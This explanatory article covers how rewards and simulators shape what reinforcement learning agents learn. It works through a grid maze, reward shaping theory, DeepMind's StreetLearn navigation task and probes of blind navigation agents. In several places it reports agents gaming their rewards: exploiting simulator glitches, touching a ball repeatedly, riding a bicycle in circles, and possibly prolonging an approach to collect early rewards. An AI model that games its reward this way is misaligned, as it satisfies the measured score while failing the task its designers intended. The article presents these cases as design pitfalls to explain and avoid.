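# How rewards and simulated environments shape what reinforcement learning agents know of their world

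## How a task is specified for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to train players of Go and of video games, controllers for walking robots, and language models. The agent usually receives observations and rewards but no description of its world, yet a well-trained agent behaves as though it knew that world. It is harder to establish what the agent has learned about its world than how well it performs, and what it learns depends heavily on how its designers set up the task.

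Training is a loop. At each step the world is in some state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The agent receives an observation, which may show all or only part of the state, and chooses an action. The environment (whatever the agent acts on and observes during training, whether a simulator or the physical world) then moves to a next state and returns a reward. One run from a starting state to an end point is an episode. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes the procedure as two short algorithms. The inner one produces an episode by alternating the agent's choices with the environment's responses. The outer one calls the inner one repeatedly and, after each episode, adjusts the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network,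 a large mathematical function with numerical settings that training adjusts.

What the agent learns to maximise is reward added up over time, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. According to Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor keeps the total finite when a task has no end and favours reaching a goal sooner. 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction stops at each step.

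The return depends on chance and on the agent's future choices, so agents work with estimates of it. The value function gives the expected return from each state. A Q-value is the expected return from a state when the agent takes a particular action first. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts that confusion first in a list of practical pitfalls. A position one move from the exit of a maze may have a high value even if the agent gets no reward for reaching it.

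### A maze worked by hand

Take a grid of three rows and four columns, with the goal in the top right corner and walls on two squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Moves are reliable, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was. The move that enters the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. For an agent that always takes a shortest route, the values are these:

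| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.656 | 0.729 | wall | goal |
| Middle row | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 0.656 | wall | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The square below the goal is one move away, so its value is 1. From the square to the left of that one, the reward arrives a move later and counts for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Each further move multiplies by 0.9 again, down to 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for the two squares that lie five moves out. The upper wall matters a good deal. The square just to its left sits two columns from the goal, but the way round takes four moves, so its value is 0.729. Take the wall away and that value rises to 0.9. (Some authors discount the first reward as well. That multiplies every entry by 0.9 and changes no decision.)

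Nobody has to trace the routes to get these numbers. Each value depends only on the values next door, through a relation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γV(s′)

V(s) is the value of state s, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and s′ is the state to which the action leads. If moves are unreliable, V(s′) becomes an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The procedure, called value iteration, starts with every value at zero and applies the rule to all the squares at once. The first pass gives the square below the goal a value of 1, the second gives that square's two neighbours a value of 0.9, and after five passes the values stop changing. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) runs value iteration on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, and reaches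 the optimal values after 10 passes with a discount factor of 0.95.

In the middle row, third column, moving right has a Q-value of 0.9, moving up into the wall has 0.81 because it wastes a move, and moving left or down has 0.729. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

### What the designer supplies

Whoever builds such a task makes three separate choices, and the maze description above already contains all of them.

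Specifying a task includes defining what the agent can sense and do. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard software interface in which the designer declares the spaces of possible observations and valid actions, then writes one function that starts an episode and another that carries out an action. The choice of observations strongly affects what the agent must work out for itself. Suppose the maze agent's only sensor counts how many sides of its square are blocked. Four squares then look identical because each has two blocked sides, although their values range from 0.656 to 0.9 and no single move is right in all four. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the everyday example of a view of a door that could come from many places in a building. An agent in that position has to combine its present observation with what it saw and did earlier, which it would not need to do if it received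 its coordinates at every step.

The designer next chooses how the environment responds. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For the maze, it is a table of 36 entries, covering four moves from each of nine squares, and every outcome is certain. For a simulated robot arm, it is a physics engine and can't be written out as a table.

The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number for what happens at each step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. This is true even when the reward function the designer wrote doesn't match what they wanted. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball, and that might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win.

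Code often combines these choices. In Oh's algorithm, a single function call returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. They are still separate choices, because moving the goal to the bottom left corner changes every value in the maze but leaves the walls and the effects of moving as they were.

### Why the environment is usually a simulator

An agent that learns by trial and error needs many trials, and the early ones go badly. With robots or cars, as Oh notes, real interaction can be costly, slow or unsafe. A simulator is easy to reset, and engineers can stage a dangerous situation in it as often as they like. Simulation can also produce data much faster. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting 76,000 recorded runs on real robots for the DROID dataset. By comparison,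 it says, the developers of GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, generated 780,000 simulated runs in 11 hours. Software that keeps simulation and training on one graphics processor is 100 to 1,000 times faster than older setups, and can train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes.

Every simulator leaves things out, sometimes to simplify computation. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), many simulations simplify the contact between objects or use coarse time steps, which can produce motion that looks plausible but is physically wrong. The physics engine MuJoCo lets solid objects overlap slightly so that its equations stay easy to solve. This is harmless for many tasks, but a simulated part may slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam.

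*Physical AI* sorts the mismatches between simulation and reality into four gaps. The simulated dynamics may be wrong because the values for friction or motor delay are inaccurate or because a mechanism is missing. The simulated observations may be wrong, as when a real depth camera loses its signal on shiny surfaces and the simulated one does not. The rule for success may accept an outcome that would not count in reality, such as a part that reaches the right depth but would not hold. These first three gaps correspond closely to the designer's three choices. The fourth is that training may not cover the starting positions, objects and tasks the robot meets later.

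An agent can also learn things that are true only of the simulator. If a glitch in the contact calculations leads to reward, training will favour a policy that exploits it. The monograph recommends replaying successful runs with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds. How much this matters depends on the task. Walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with the physics randomly varied, now routinely work on real legged robots without further training. Policies for handling objects usually still require some real-world data.

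### Training with and without a model

Model-free training adjusts the policy or the values directly from experience. Suppose the maze agent starts with every value at zero. After each move, it shifts the value of the square it just left halfway towards a target, which is the reward it received plus 0.9 times the value of the square it reached. This is called temporal-difference learning. The first time the agent enters the goal, the value of the square below the goal rises from 0 to 0.5. If the agent takes the same route in the next episode, the value of the square before that one rises from 0 to 0.225 (half of 0.9 × 0.5), and the value of the square below the goal rises to 0.75. Value spreads backwards from the goal over repeated visits, without the agent ever recording where a move leads.

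*Reinforcement Learning* points out, however, that state values alone do not yield a policy. To use the numbers in the maze table, the agent would have to know which square each move leads to. Q-values attach the number to the move itself, so an agent with good Q-values can act well without any explicit model of what its actions do.

Model-based training adds a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The designers may supply this model, as with the rules of a board game, or the agent may learn it from experience. A planning procedure then tests actions in the model before the agent takes them in the environment. This can greatly reduce how much the agent needs to interact with it. Oh adds that the same model can serve several tasks, because changing the reward function does not change the dynamics.

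Designers build the model into a model-based agent, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, so they know where it is. How accurate the model is remains an open question, and for a model-free agent, so does whether it has a model at all.

### Four claims about what an agent knows

Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes the lack of a precise definition and describes the experimental findings as mixed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies the term to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with prediction or decisions. Li and colleagues require only a nontrivial representation of the present state and leave the effects of actions to future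 work. Oh says the term traditionally meant an explicit model of dynamics. It seems best to reserve "world model" for an approximation of the transition function that is good enough to predict the results of actions, and to split the looser talk of an agent "having a model" into four claims, ordered from the one that attributes least to the agent to the one that attributes most.

The most modest claim about what an agent knows is that its internal activity holds facts about the present state. Such a state representation need not predict anything. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and represents the robot's position on a floor plan. Researchers usually test for a state representation with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a given fact from the network's activity. A successful probe can mislead in two ways. The fact may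 already have been easy to read from the input; finding an agent's position in its network would show nothing if the agent is given its coordinates. The network may also hold the fact without using it, so careful experimenters also alter the activity and check whether the output changes. Researchers need to examine the network's activity because good performance alone doesn't show what the network represents. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, yet few people would call the table a model of the game.

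More ambitious is the claim that the agent's values track what matters for reward. Such values carry information about the future, since they register how much reward lies ahead and shift when something relevant changes, as the maze values do when the upper wall goes. They can also be blind to large parts of the environment. Removing the lower wall opens a new square but no shorter route, and all nine values in the table stay exactly as they were. This is a small case of value equivalence, the fact that different transition functions can give the same values. (Q-values are more informative here. Without the wall, the Q-value of moving right from the bottom left corner goes from 0.590 to 0.656.)

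A further claim is that the agent encodes the transition function of its training environment. In the maze this means all 36 entries, including those for moves that a good policy never makes. The precise version of the claim bounds the error in each predicted probability. An agent with this knowledge could plan a route to a new goal in the bottom left corner without more experience of the maze, whereas an agent with only the old state values would head for the old goal. The later claims do not always imply the earlier ones, however, since an agent could have an accurate transition table and poor values, for instance because it has not yet done any planning.

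The most demanding claim is that what the agent encodes also holds outside the simulator. An agent could reproduce its simulator perfectly and still be wrong about the world wherever the simulator is wrong. Sometimes the error is obvious at once. *Physical AI* describes robots that stall while pulling open a real office drawer because the simulated drawer lacked a soft-close damper and a catch. But an agent can also behave well despite an error. Suppose a real robot in the maze slips on one move in five and stays where it was. The value of a square five moves out is then about 0.58 instead of 0.656, and a model learned from the simulator, where moves never slip, predicts the wrong next square a fifth of the time. The best moves don't change, so the robot still takes the best route, and its success is weak evidence that its model is right.

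## A delivery task in Street View images of real cities

StreetLearn is a training environment that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built from Google Street View photographs. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, used it to train agents to find their way across parts of New York, London and Paris. The agent sees photographs of real streets, but it moves by rules that hold only in the simulator, and the simulator calculates its reward from a map that the agent is not shown.

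### The city as the agent meets it

Street View consists of 360-degree panoramas, each tagged with the place where the camera stood. StreetLearn links neighbouring panoramas into a network, and the agent occupies one panorama at a time. The regions contain between 7,000 and 65,500 panoramas, about 10 metres apart on average, and stretch up to 5 kilometres. The designers left the connections unchanged, including tunnels, footpaths and complex junctions.

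At each step the agent receives a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels that covers a 60-degree slice of the panorama. Its five actions are turning left or right by 22.5 degrees, turning left or right by 67.5 degrees, and moving forward. Moving forward takes it to the next panorama if a connection lies within view (the most central one if there are several) and otherwise does nothing. The outcome of each action is fixed, so the transition function is a table, as in the maze, but much bigger. The smallest region, around Wall Street, has 6,917 panoramas. With 16 headings at each and five actions, its table has about 550,000 entries.

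The goal reaches the agent as a list of 644 numbers, one for each of 644 landmarks that the designers picked by hand across the three cities. Each number expresses how close the goal lies to one landmark, compared with the others:

gᵢ = exp(−α dᵢ) / (the sum of exp(−α dₖ) over all landmarks k), with α = 0.002

Here dᵢ is the distance from the goal to landmark i. With distances in metres, a landmark 1 kilometre farther from the goal than another gets about 14% of the other's weight, and one 3 kilometres farther gets about 0.2%. In effect, the list describes the goal's neighbourhood. It stays the same as the agent moves, so the agent has to work out its own position from the pictures.

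*The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset* (Mirowski, Banki-Horvath and colleagues, 2019) reports that the simulator stores each panorama's latitude, longitude, altitude, camera orientation and list of neighbours, and can compute the direction of the shortest route to the goal. The navigation agent observes none of this, but the map still shapes its training because the designers use it to calculate rewards and choose goals.

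### What the courier earns

Mirowski and colleagues call this the courier task. The agent starts at a random place, facing a random direction, and receives a goal. Coming within 100 metres of the goal, roughly one city block, counts as a delivery, and the agent then receives a new random goal. An episode lasts 1,000 actions. The reward for each delivery is proportional to the length of the shortest route from where the agent received the goal, so a longer delivery earns more but a detour doesn't. Because the agent can't choose its goals, the larger rewards for distant ones make long deliveries count for more without changing which route is best.

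This reward is very sparse. An untrained agent will almost never stumble on a goal several kilometres away, and discounting makes matters worse. At the discount factor of 0.99 that the designers used, a delivery 350 moves away counts for only 3% of its face value. They therefore added an early reward near the goal:

early reward = max(0, min(1, (200 − d) / 100)) × the payment for the delivery

where d is the agent's distance from the goal in metres. At 150 metres the fraction is (200 − 150) / 100 = 0.5, so the agent earns half the delivery payment. At 200 metres or more it earns nothing, and at 100 metres the fraction reaches 1 and the delivery is complete.

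With the formula alone, an agent could move back and forth 110 metres from the goal and collect nine tenths of the full reward at every step. To prevent this, the agent receives an early reward only once per panorama, and only if it is getting closer to the goal.

The rules prevent endless harvesting, but the route still affects the total. If the agent walks straight towards the goal past panoramas 10 metres apart, it collects 0.1 of the payment at 190 metres, 0.2 at 180 metres and so on up to 0.9 at 110 metres, which adds up to 4.5 payments before the delivery. On a slanting approach that gains only 5 metres per move, it would pass about twice as many panoramas and collect 9.5 payments. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer path to the goal could earn "slightly more", but by the formula as printed, the difference could be large where the streets allow such an approach.

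According to the paper's appendix, the learning algorithm clipped every reward at 1. The published scores run to several hundred per episode, so the reward for a single delivery must be far more than 1 before clipping. Taken literally, the appendix means the agent learned from a reward of 1 at almost every rewarded step, whether it had completed a long delivery or only come 10 metres closer to the goal. The larger rewards for long deliveries would then raise the scores but hardly affect the training.

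### Why a curriculum and not a wider reward

Starting the early reward farther from the goal gives the agent more guidance. When the designers tried this in the region around New York University, larger radii helped a good deal, but scattering random rewards through the streets to encourage exploration did not. They nevertheless kept the radius at 200 metres and relied on a curriculum, a training schedule that starts with easy cases and adds harder ones. At first every goal lay within 500 metres of the agent. The permitted distance then grew until it covered the whole region, 3.5 kilometres in the smaller New York areas and 5 kilometres in central London.

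One of their reasons was that a curriculum keeps training close to what the agent experiences in tests. The other was that, with a wide reward zone, the agent might learn to follow the rising rewards instead of reading the goal. It could easily do so because its network receives the previous reward as an input. Such an agent could deliver reliably without knowing where anything is, so a more generous reward can reduce the knowledge that the task requires.

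A curriculum also builds in assumptions, and StreetLearn's assumed that goals close by in a straight line are easy to reach. In the South Shore region of Pittsburgh, the agent failed completely, scoring 1 per episode, while a program that follows shortest paths on the graph scored 737. Mirowski and colleagues attribute this to the terrain. From the top of Duquesne Hill, a goal across the river may be 500 metres away in a straight line but kilometres away by road, so the first goals were probably not easy.

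### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can lead an agent to collect the added rewards instead of completing the task. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In a toy version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then yields (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so with no discounting the agent gets more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

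Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for a move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the toy problem the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, so a step back now costs an extra 3 and the round trip yields −2. More generally, almost everything cancels when the extra rewards are added up over an episode. For the first two moves, with the second discounted as usual:

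[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, and after T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ(s₀) is the same for all policies because the starting state doesn't depend on the policy. The other term shrinks to zero in a task that runs forever, as long as the potentials are bounded. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds the condition that this term must not depend on what the agent did. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential of every end state to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the gaps between actions don't change.

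In the maze from the previous section, the values in the table can serve as potentials, with zero at the goal. From the middle row, third column, moving right then earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and so does every other move along a shortest route. Moving left earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent can therefore tell a good move from a bad one before value spreads back from the goal. The designer has to solve the maze first to get these values, so in practice designers use a rough guess.

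Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with the potentials built into its Q-values. The potential can therefore be read as a first guess about the environment, which experience can correct. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that isn't potential-based, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

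StreetLearn's early reward doesn't have the potential-based form. It is never negative, so an agent that retreats from 120 metres to 160 metres loses no reward, and the total depends on how many panoramas the agent passes. Adding the list of visited panoramas to the state and basing the potential on the early reward collected so far wouldn't fix this, because the potential at delivery would then depend on the route, and nothing later would cancel it. The designers could have made the early reward safe if they had rewarded the agent only for changes in the fraction, penalized it for retreats, and subtracted the balance at delivery.

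So the theorem offers no guarantee here, though it doesn't show that the agent went wrong either. The published results suggest that little harm resulted, at least in Manhattan. They count only the rewards for completed deliveries, so time spent prolonging the final approach would lower the score. In the 2019 experiments, the agent trained on Wall Street scored 782 against 809 for the shortest-path program, and the one trained on Union Square scored 721 against 750. Extra time near the goal can therefore account for a shortfall of at most 3 or 4%.

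### What the agent learned about the streets

The main agent, CityNav, has a network in three parts. An image network turns the picture into a list of features. A goal pathway, the only part that receives the description of the goal, combines it with those features and passes just 64 numbers to the policy network, which chooses the action and estimates the value. The goal pathway and the policy network both carry a memory from one step to the next. Mirowski and colleagues hoped that this bottleneck would make the goal pathway learn the particular city and send out something like directions, while the rest of the network learned how to see and move along streets in general. A second agent, MultiCityNav, has a separate goal pathway for each city but uses the same image network and policy network in all of them.

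The agent was trained with supervised learning as well as reward. Its goal pathway had to predict the agent's compass heading, in 16 bins, and a separate error term penalised wrong predictions at each step, using the simulator's record as the right answer. This improved navigation in several versions of the agent, although the agent could learn the task without it. If researchers find the heading encoded in this network, they can't attribute it to the courier reward.

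One way to check whether CityNav uses the goal is to train an agent without the goal description. That agent learned to move in circles of increasing radius, which is a reasonable way to search when the goal could be anywhere, but it scored poorly. The full agent's success therefore isn't just due to efficient exploration of the street graph.

The designers also ran a harder test, using goals the agent never had in training. They divided the map into squares, withheld a quarter of the possible goals, and trained the agent on the rest. They then froze the network and tested it on the withheld goals. In 2018 they described goals by landmarks, as above, and in 2019 they repeated the test using latitude and longitude instead.

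| Goal description | Side of withheld squares | Goals missed | Score on withheld goals | Score on training goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (2018) | about 0.25 km | 11% | 567 | 655 |
| Landmarks (2018) | about 0.5 km | 20% | 293 | 637 |
| Landmarks (2018) | about 1 km | 38% | 164 | 623 |
| Coordinates (2019) | about 0.5 km | 0% | 724 | 719 |
| Coordinates (2019) | about 1 km | 2% | 605 | 719 |

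During training, the agent could walk freely through the withheld squares but never had to deliver there, so the first three rows don't necessarily show large gaps in what it knew about the city. It also covered the first half of the distance to a withheld goal in roughly the same time whatever the size of the squares, but got lost towards the end. The designers suspected the landmark description was the cause, since the largest squares contain several landmarks and a goal among them produces a list of numbers unlike any in training. The 2019 results support this explanation, though the two papers define their regions differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The fall from 38% to 2% suggests that the agent's main difficulty was interpreting the landmark description rather than knowing the streets.

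CityNav could head for places it had never had as goals, at least when they lay between its training goals. An agent that had memorised a separate set of turns for each training goal would not have known how to reach a new one. So CityNav must have had some knowledge of the street layout that wasn't tied to one goal, though it may have been much less than the full transition table.

### Moving to a new district

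No agent can know the streets of a city it has never seen, so MultiCityNav needs some training in each new place. The designers first trained it on several Manhattan districts other than Wall Street, then froze the image and policy networks and trained only a new goal pathway on Wall Street. The agent did better there when it had trained on more districts beforehand, and after four it did about as well as an agent trained on all five districts together. The 2019 version was harder because two of the four earlier regions were in Pittsburgh. The transferred agent scored 541, compared with 745 for an agent trained jointly on five regions and 782 for one trained on Wall Street alone.

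The experiment separates knowledge that transfers between places from knowledge of a particular place, while a single score combines the two. The frozen parts were useful in streets they hadn't been trained on, so what they contained can't have been a map of particular places. The agent had to learn whatever was specific to Wall Street in the new pathway, through more trial and error. Even the basic training schedule took 2 billion steps for the region around New York University and 4 billion for London, at about 6,000 steps a second.

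An agent can get some of that local knowledge from aerial images. In *Cross-View Policy Learning for Street Navigation*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on paired street-level and aerial images of four regions, with extra terms that pushed it to treat the two views alike. They then trained its goal pathway for an unfamiliar part of Manhattan using only aerial images. With no street-level training in that district, the agent reached 34.5% of its goals there, compared with 10.5% for an agent that had never used aerial images. The aerial stage was slow, taking another 500 million steps, but the result shows that the goal pathway can learn something about a district's layout from aerial images that carries over to street-level ones.

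### Reading position and direction from the network

The designers also trained probes to read three facts from the 256 units of the goal pathway: the agent's position, the goal's position, and the goal's direction relative to the way the agent was facing. The position probes predicted which square, 100 metres on a side, contained the agent or the goal. (A later section discusses what probes can prove about internal maps.)

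The agent receives the goal's position as input, but not its own. The probe still recovered the agent's position along routes through London, though noisily, which is evidence of a state representation. The probe's estimates of the goal's direction were off by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 90 for guessing. This is weak support for what the designers had hoped to find, and they concluded that the units don't hold anything like a regular coordinate grid.

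The agent delivers efficiently even though its goal pathway encodes the goal's location poorly. The information may be sharper in the policy network, which the probes didn't cover. Or the agent may have little use for the straight-line direction. It needs to know which street to take at a given corner for a given goal, and a river or one-way connections can make that quite different from the bearing. Knowing which street to take would resemble a set of Q-values more than a map. The experiments don't settle the matter. The designers didn't alter the encoded position to see whether the agent's turns changed, or test whether the network could predict the next panorama.

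### What still photographs leave out

StreetLearn's pictures contain pedestrians, cars, trees and different kinds of weather, but nothing in them moves. A delivery van parked outside a shop when the camera passed is there on every visit, so the agent can rely on it as a landmark as much as on the shop. The agent jumps about 10 metres at a time, can't collide with anything, and doesn't have to look for traffic at junctions. The street layout can't change either, as the designers note. All this makes the environment easier to learn, but even a perfect model of StreetLearn would be wrong about much of what happens in a real street.

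Later work has changed where the agent's knowledge comes from and how much of the city the simulator includes. *UrbanNav* (2025) uses more than 1,500 hours of city walking videos, paired with written instructions, so its agent learns from routes that people took. In *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?*, Dalal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used no navigation training. They placed general-purpose language models that accept images on the Street View graph of four cities and asked them to reach destinations about 2 kilometres away, with pictures only at intersections and no map. Their benchmark is called CityNav but is unrelated to DeepMind's agent of the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 54% of routes in New York and on 7 to 11% in Tokyo, Vienna and São Paulo. When it was given a memory of its earlier choices and prompted to write down the destination's location, its own estimated position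 and walking directions, it reached 94% in New York and 29 to 56% in the other cities.

These models learned what they know about Manhattan from text and images before they attempted the task, not from a courier reward. This may help explain why they do so much better in a heavily documented city. New York's regular grid and plentiful street signs must also help, so the gap between cities doesn't measure stored knowledge alone.

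*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds much of what the panoramas lack. Its simulator reconstructs Hong Kong in three dimensions from government survey data. Agents move continuously, bump into walls and railings, and share the pavement with moving pedestrians. They also have a map that marks their own position, so unlike StreetLearn's agent, they do not have to work out where they are from pictures. Of twelve language models available by August 2026, the best reached 81% of nearby, visible destinations, but none reached more than 5% of the distant ones. Human testers completed every task within the same 150-step limit. In more than half of the attempts at distant destinations, the models ended up closer to the goal than they began. They often had the right general direction but then met a barrier in the middle of a road or lost the progress they had made.

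The comparison with StreetLearn is loose, because these models had no practice in the simulator and had to stop within 15 metres of the target instead of 100. Still, knowing where the goal lay was not enough. In one set of tasks, Ju and colleagues closed a path after the agent had set out, announced the closure and marked it on the map. Agents respected the closure in 10 to 47% of attempts, depending on the model, and no model reached its destination in more than about 3%. StreetLearn could not have taught an agent to cope with closures, because its connections never close.

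## Maps and plans found inside trained agents

The probes on StreetLearn's agent did not show whether it used the position it encoded. Two later studies examined the internals of model-free agents. One found rough floor plans in the memory of agents that cannot see. The other found future moves encoded in the network of an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and editing these encoded moves could change what the agent did.

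### Crossing a house without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in a building they had never entered. The buildings were 3D scans of real ones, loaded into the Habitat simulator. At each step the agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started, along with a signal indicating whether it was within half a metre of the goal. It had no camera, no sense of touch and no map. It could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it had to stop within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 actions.

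The network was an LSTM, a common type that carries a memory from one step to the next. Its memory was a list of 3,072 numbers, reset at the start of each episode, and nothing about its design resembled a map.

The agent received a reward of 2.5 for stopping at the goal. For every other action, the reward was the number of metres by which the action shortened the walk to the goal, minus 0.001. Apart from discounting, these progress rewards are close to the safe, potential-based form of shaping. The simulator measured the walk along the shortest route around the walls, so the floor plan influenced the agent's training through the reward, much as the street map did in StreetLearn. But the blind agent never received its reward as an input, so it couldn't find the goal by following rising rewards.

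After about 2 billion steps of training, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of 1,008 test episodes, set in 18 unfamiliar buildings. Wijmans and colleagues also measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's path, counting a failure as zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, had about the same success rate but an efficiency of 83%. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way had an efficiency of 46%, even with an oracle choosing the better direction at each wall.

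The blind agents spent most of each episode close to a wall, even though the reward favours short paths. Without sight, an agent can only find a wall by walking into it. It has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when a forward move changes its position less than usual. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified collisions with 98% accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%.

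When the researchers trained an agent in a single building, with coordinates fixed to the building rather than the starting point, it did not learn to follow walls. It learned almost perfect shortest paths, but failed every test in a new building. It could memorise the one layout, so it never had to learn how to discover a layout. The reward was the same as before, so the choice of buildings and coordinates determined what sort of knowledge the agent gained.

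### A memory passed to a second agent

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agent's memory mattered by rebuilding that memory at every step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The test puts the agent at a slight disadvantage, because its history appears to begin in the middle of an episode. Agents trained with a fixed memory limit did better at that limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit the team could feasibly train, they did worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

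The next experiment tested whether a second agent could use the first agent's memory. When the first agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into the second, which they had trained separately to start from such memories. The second agent had the same starting point and goal, and its efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

That gain of 22 points overstates the value of the memory. Other second agents started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same route. The agent given the trained memory beat both by 13 points, so they must have scored about 72%. They did better than the first agent partly because the second round left out the episodes in which the first agent had failed.

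Still, 13 points is a substantial benefit, and the inherited memory worked equally well for the return journey from goal to start. The memory also allowed shortcuts. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path on the way out, and 0.55 metres on the way back. These shortcuts were more like cutting across a room than finding a new corridor, but a bare list of past moves would not have made them possible.

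The team also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw the floor plan within 2.5 metres of places the first agent had been, using that agent's final memory. The overlap between the drawn and true plans, as a share of the area covered by either, averaged 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the untrained network's. Some drawings correctly included walls the agent had never touched. If the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall opposite, as in a corridor.

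### What the blind agents' maps leave out

Blind agents often wander into a side room and come back. Of the 216 episodes that Wijmans and colleagues labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one such excursion, and these lasted 101 steps on average. A decoder trained to mark everywhere the agent had been was less confident about excursions than about the rest of the route, and the second agents tended to skip them. The researchers conclude that the memory keeps what helps the agent reach its goal and drops much of the rest. This fits the reward, which gives the agent little reason to store the shape of a dead end it has already left. But failing to decode something is weak evidence that it is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining neural networks, notes that the probe may not be expressive enough.

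The agent's senses seem to matter too. Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to draw floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than an untrained network's on overlap (40.1% against 42.9%) but higher on a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). The team suspects that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the corridor has less need to store it. Still, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* that sighted agents encode some layout, including which locations they can reach, and that switching off certain single neurons changes their behaviour dramatically.

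The building changes between episodes, so its layout is part of the hidden state that a blind agent has to discover. The decoded floor plans and collisions are therefore evidence that the agent holds a state representation, which is the most modest of the four claims about what an agent knows. The agent's position doesn't count as evidence because it is one of the agent's inputs.

In a further experiment, the researchers switched off the second agent's position readings, so it had to work out where it was from the inherited memory and its own moves, including moves that ran into walls. It often reached goals up to 5 metres away. The memory thus supports some prediction of what actions lead to (the transition function), at least over short distances and after another network has trained to use it.

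None of this tests the claim about reality outside the simulator. The layouts came from real buildings, but the agent's movements and position readings were free of error. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from 262 episodes with a physical robot. It reports elements of the scene's structure in the memory of its sighted agent, along with short-term plans and a learned model of how the robot moves.

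### What a probe can and cannot establish

The decoder that drew the floor plans was large and had trained on many buildings. It could have learned that corridors have two walls, and then drawn the second wall without finding it in the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues accept that predictions about unvisited places also depend on such general knowledge. The comparison with an untrained network shows that the agent's training put something useful in the memory, but not how much of the map was already there and how much the decoder inferred from a record of the route and the collisions.

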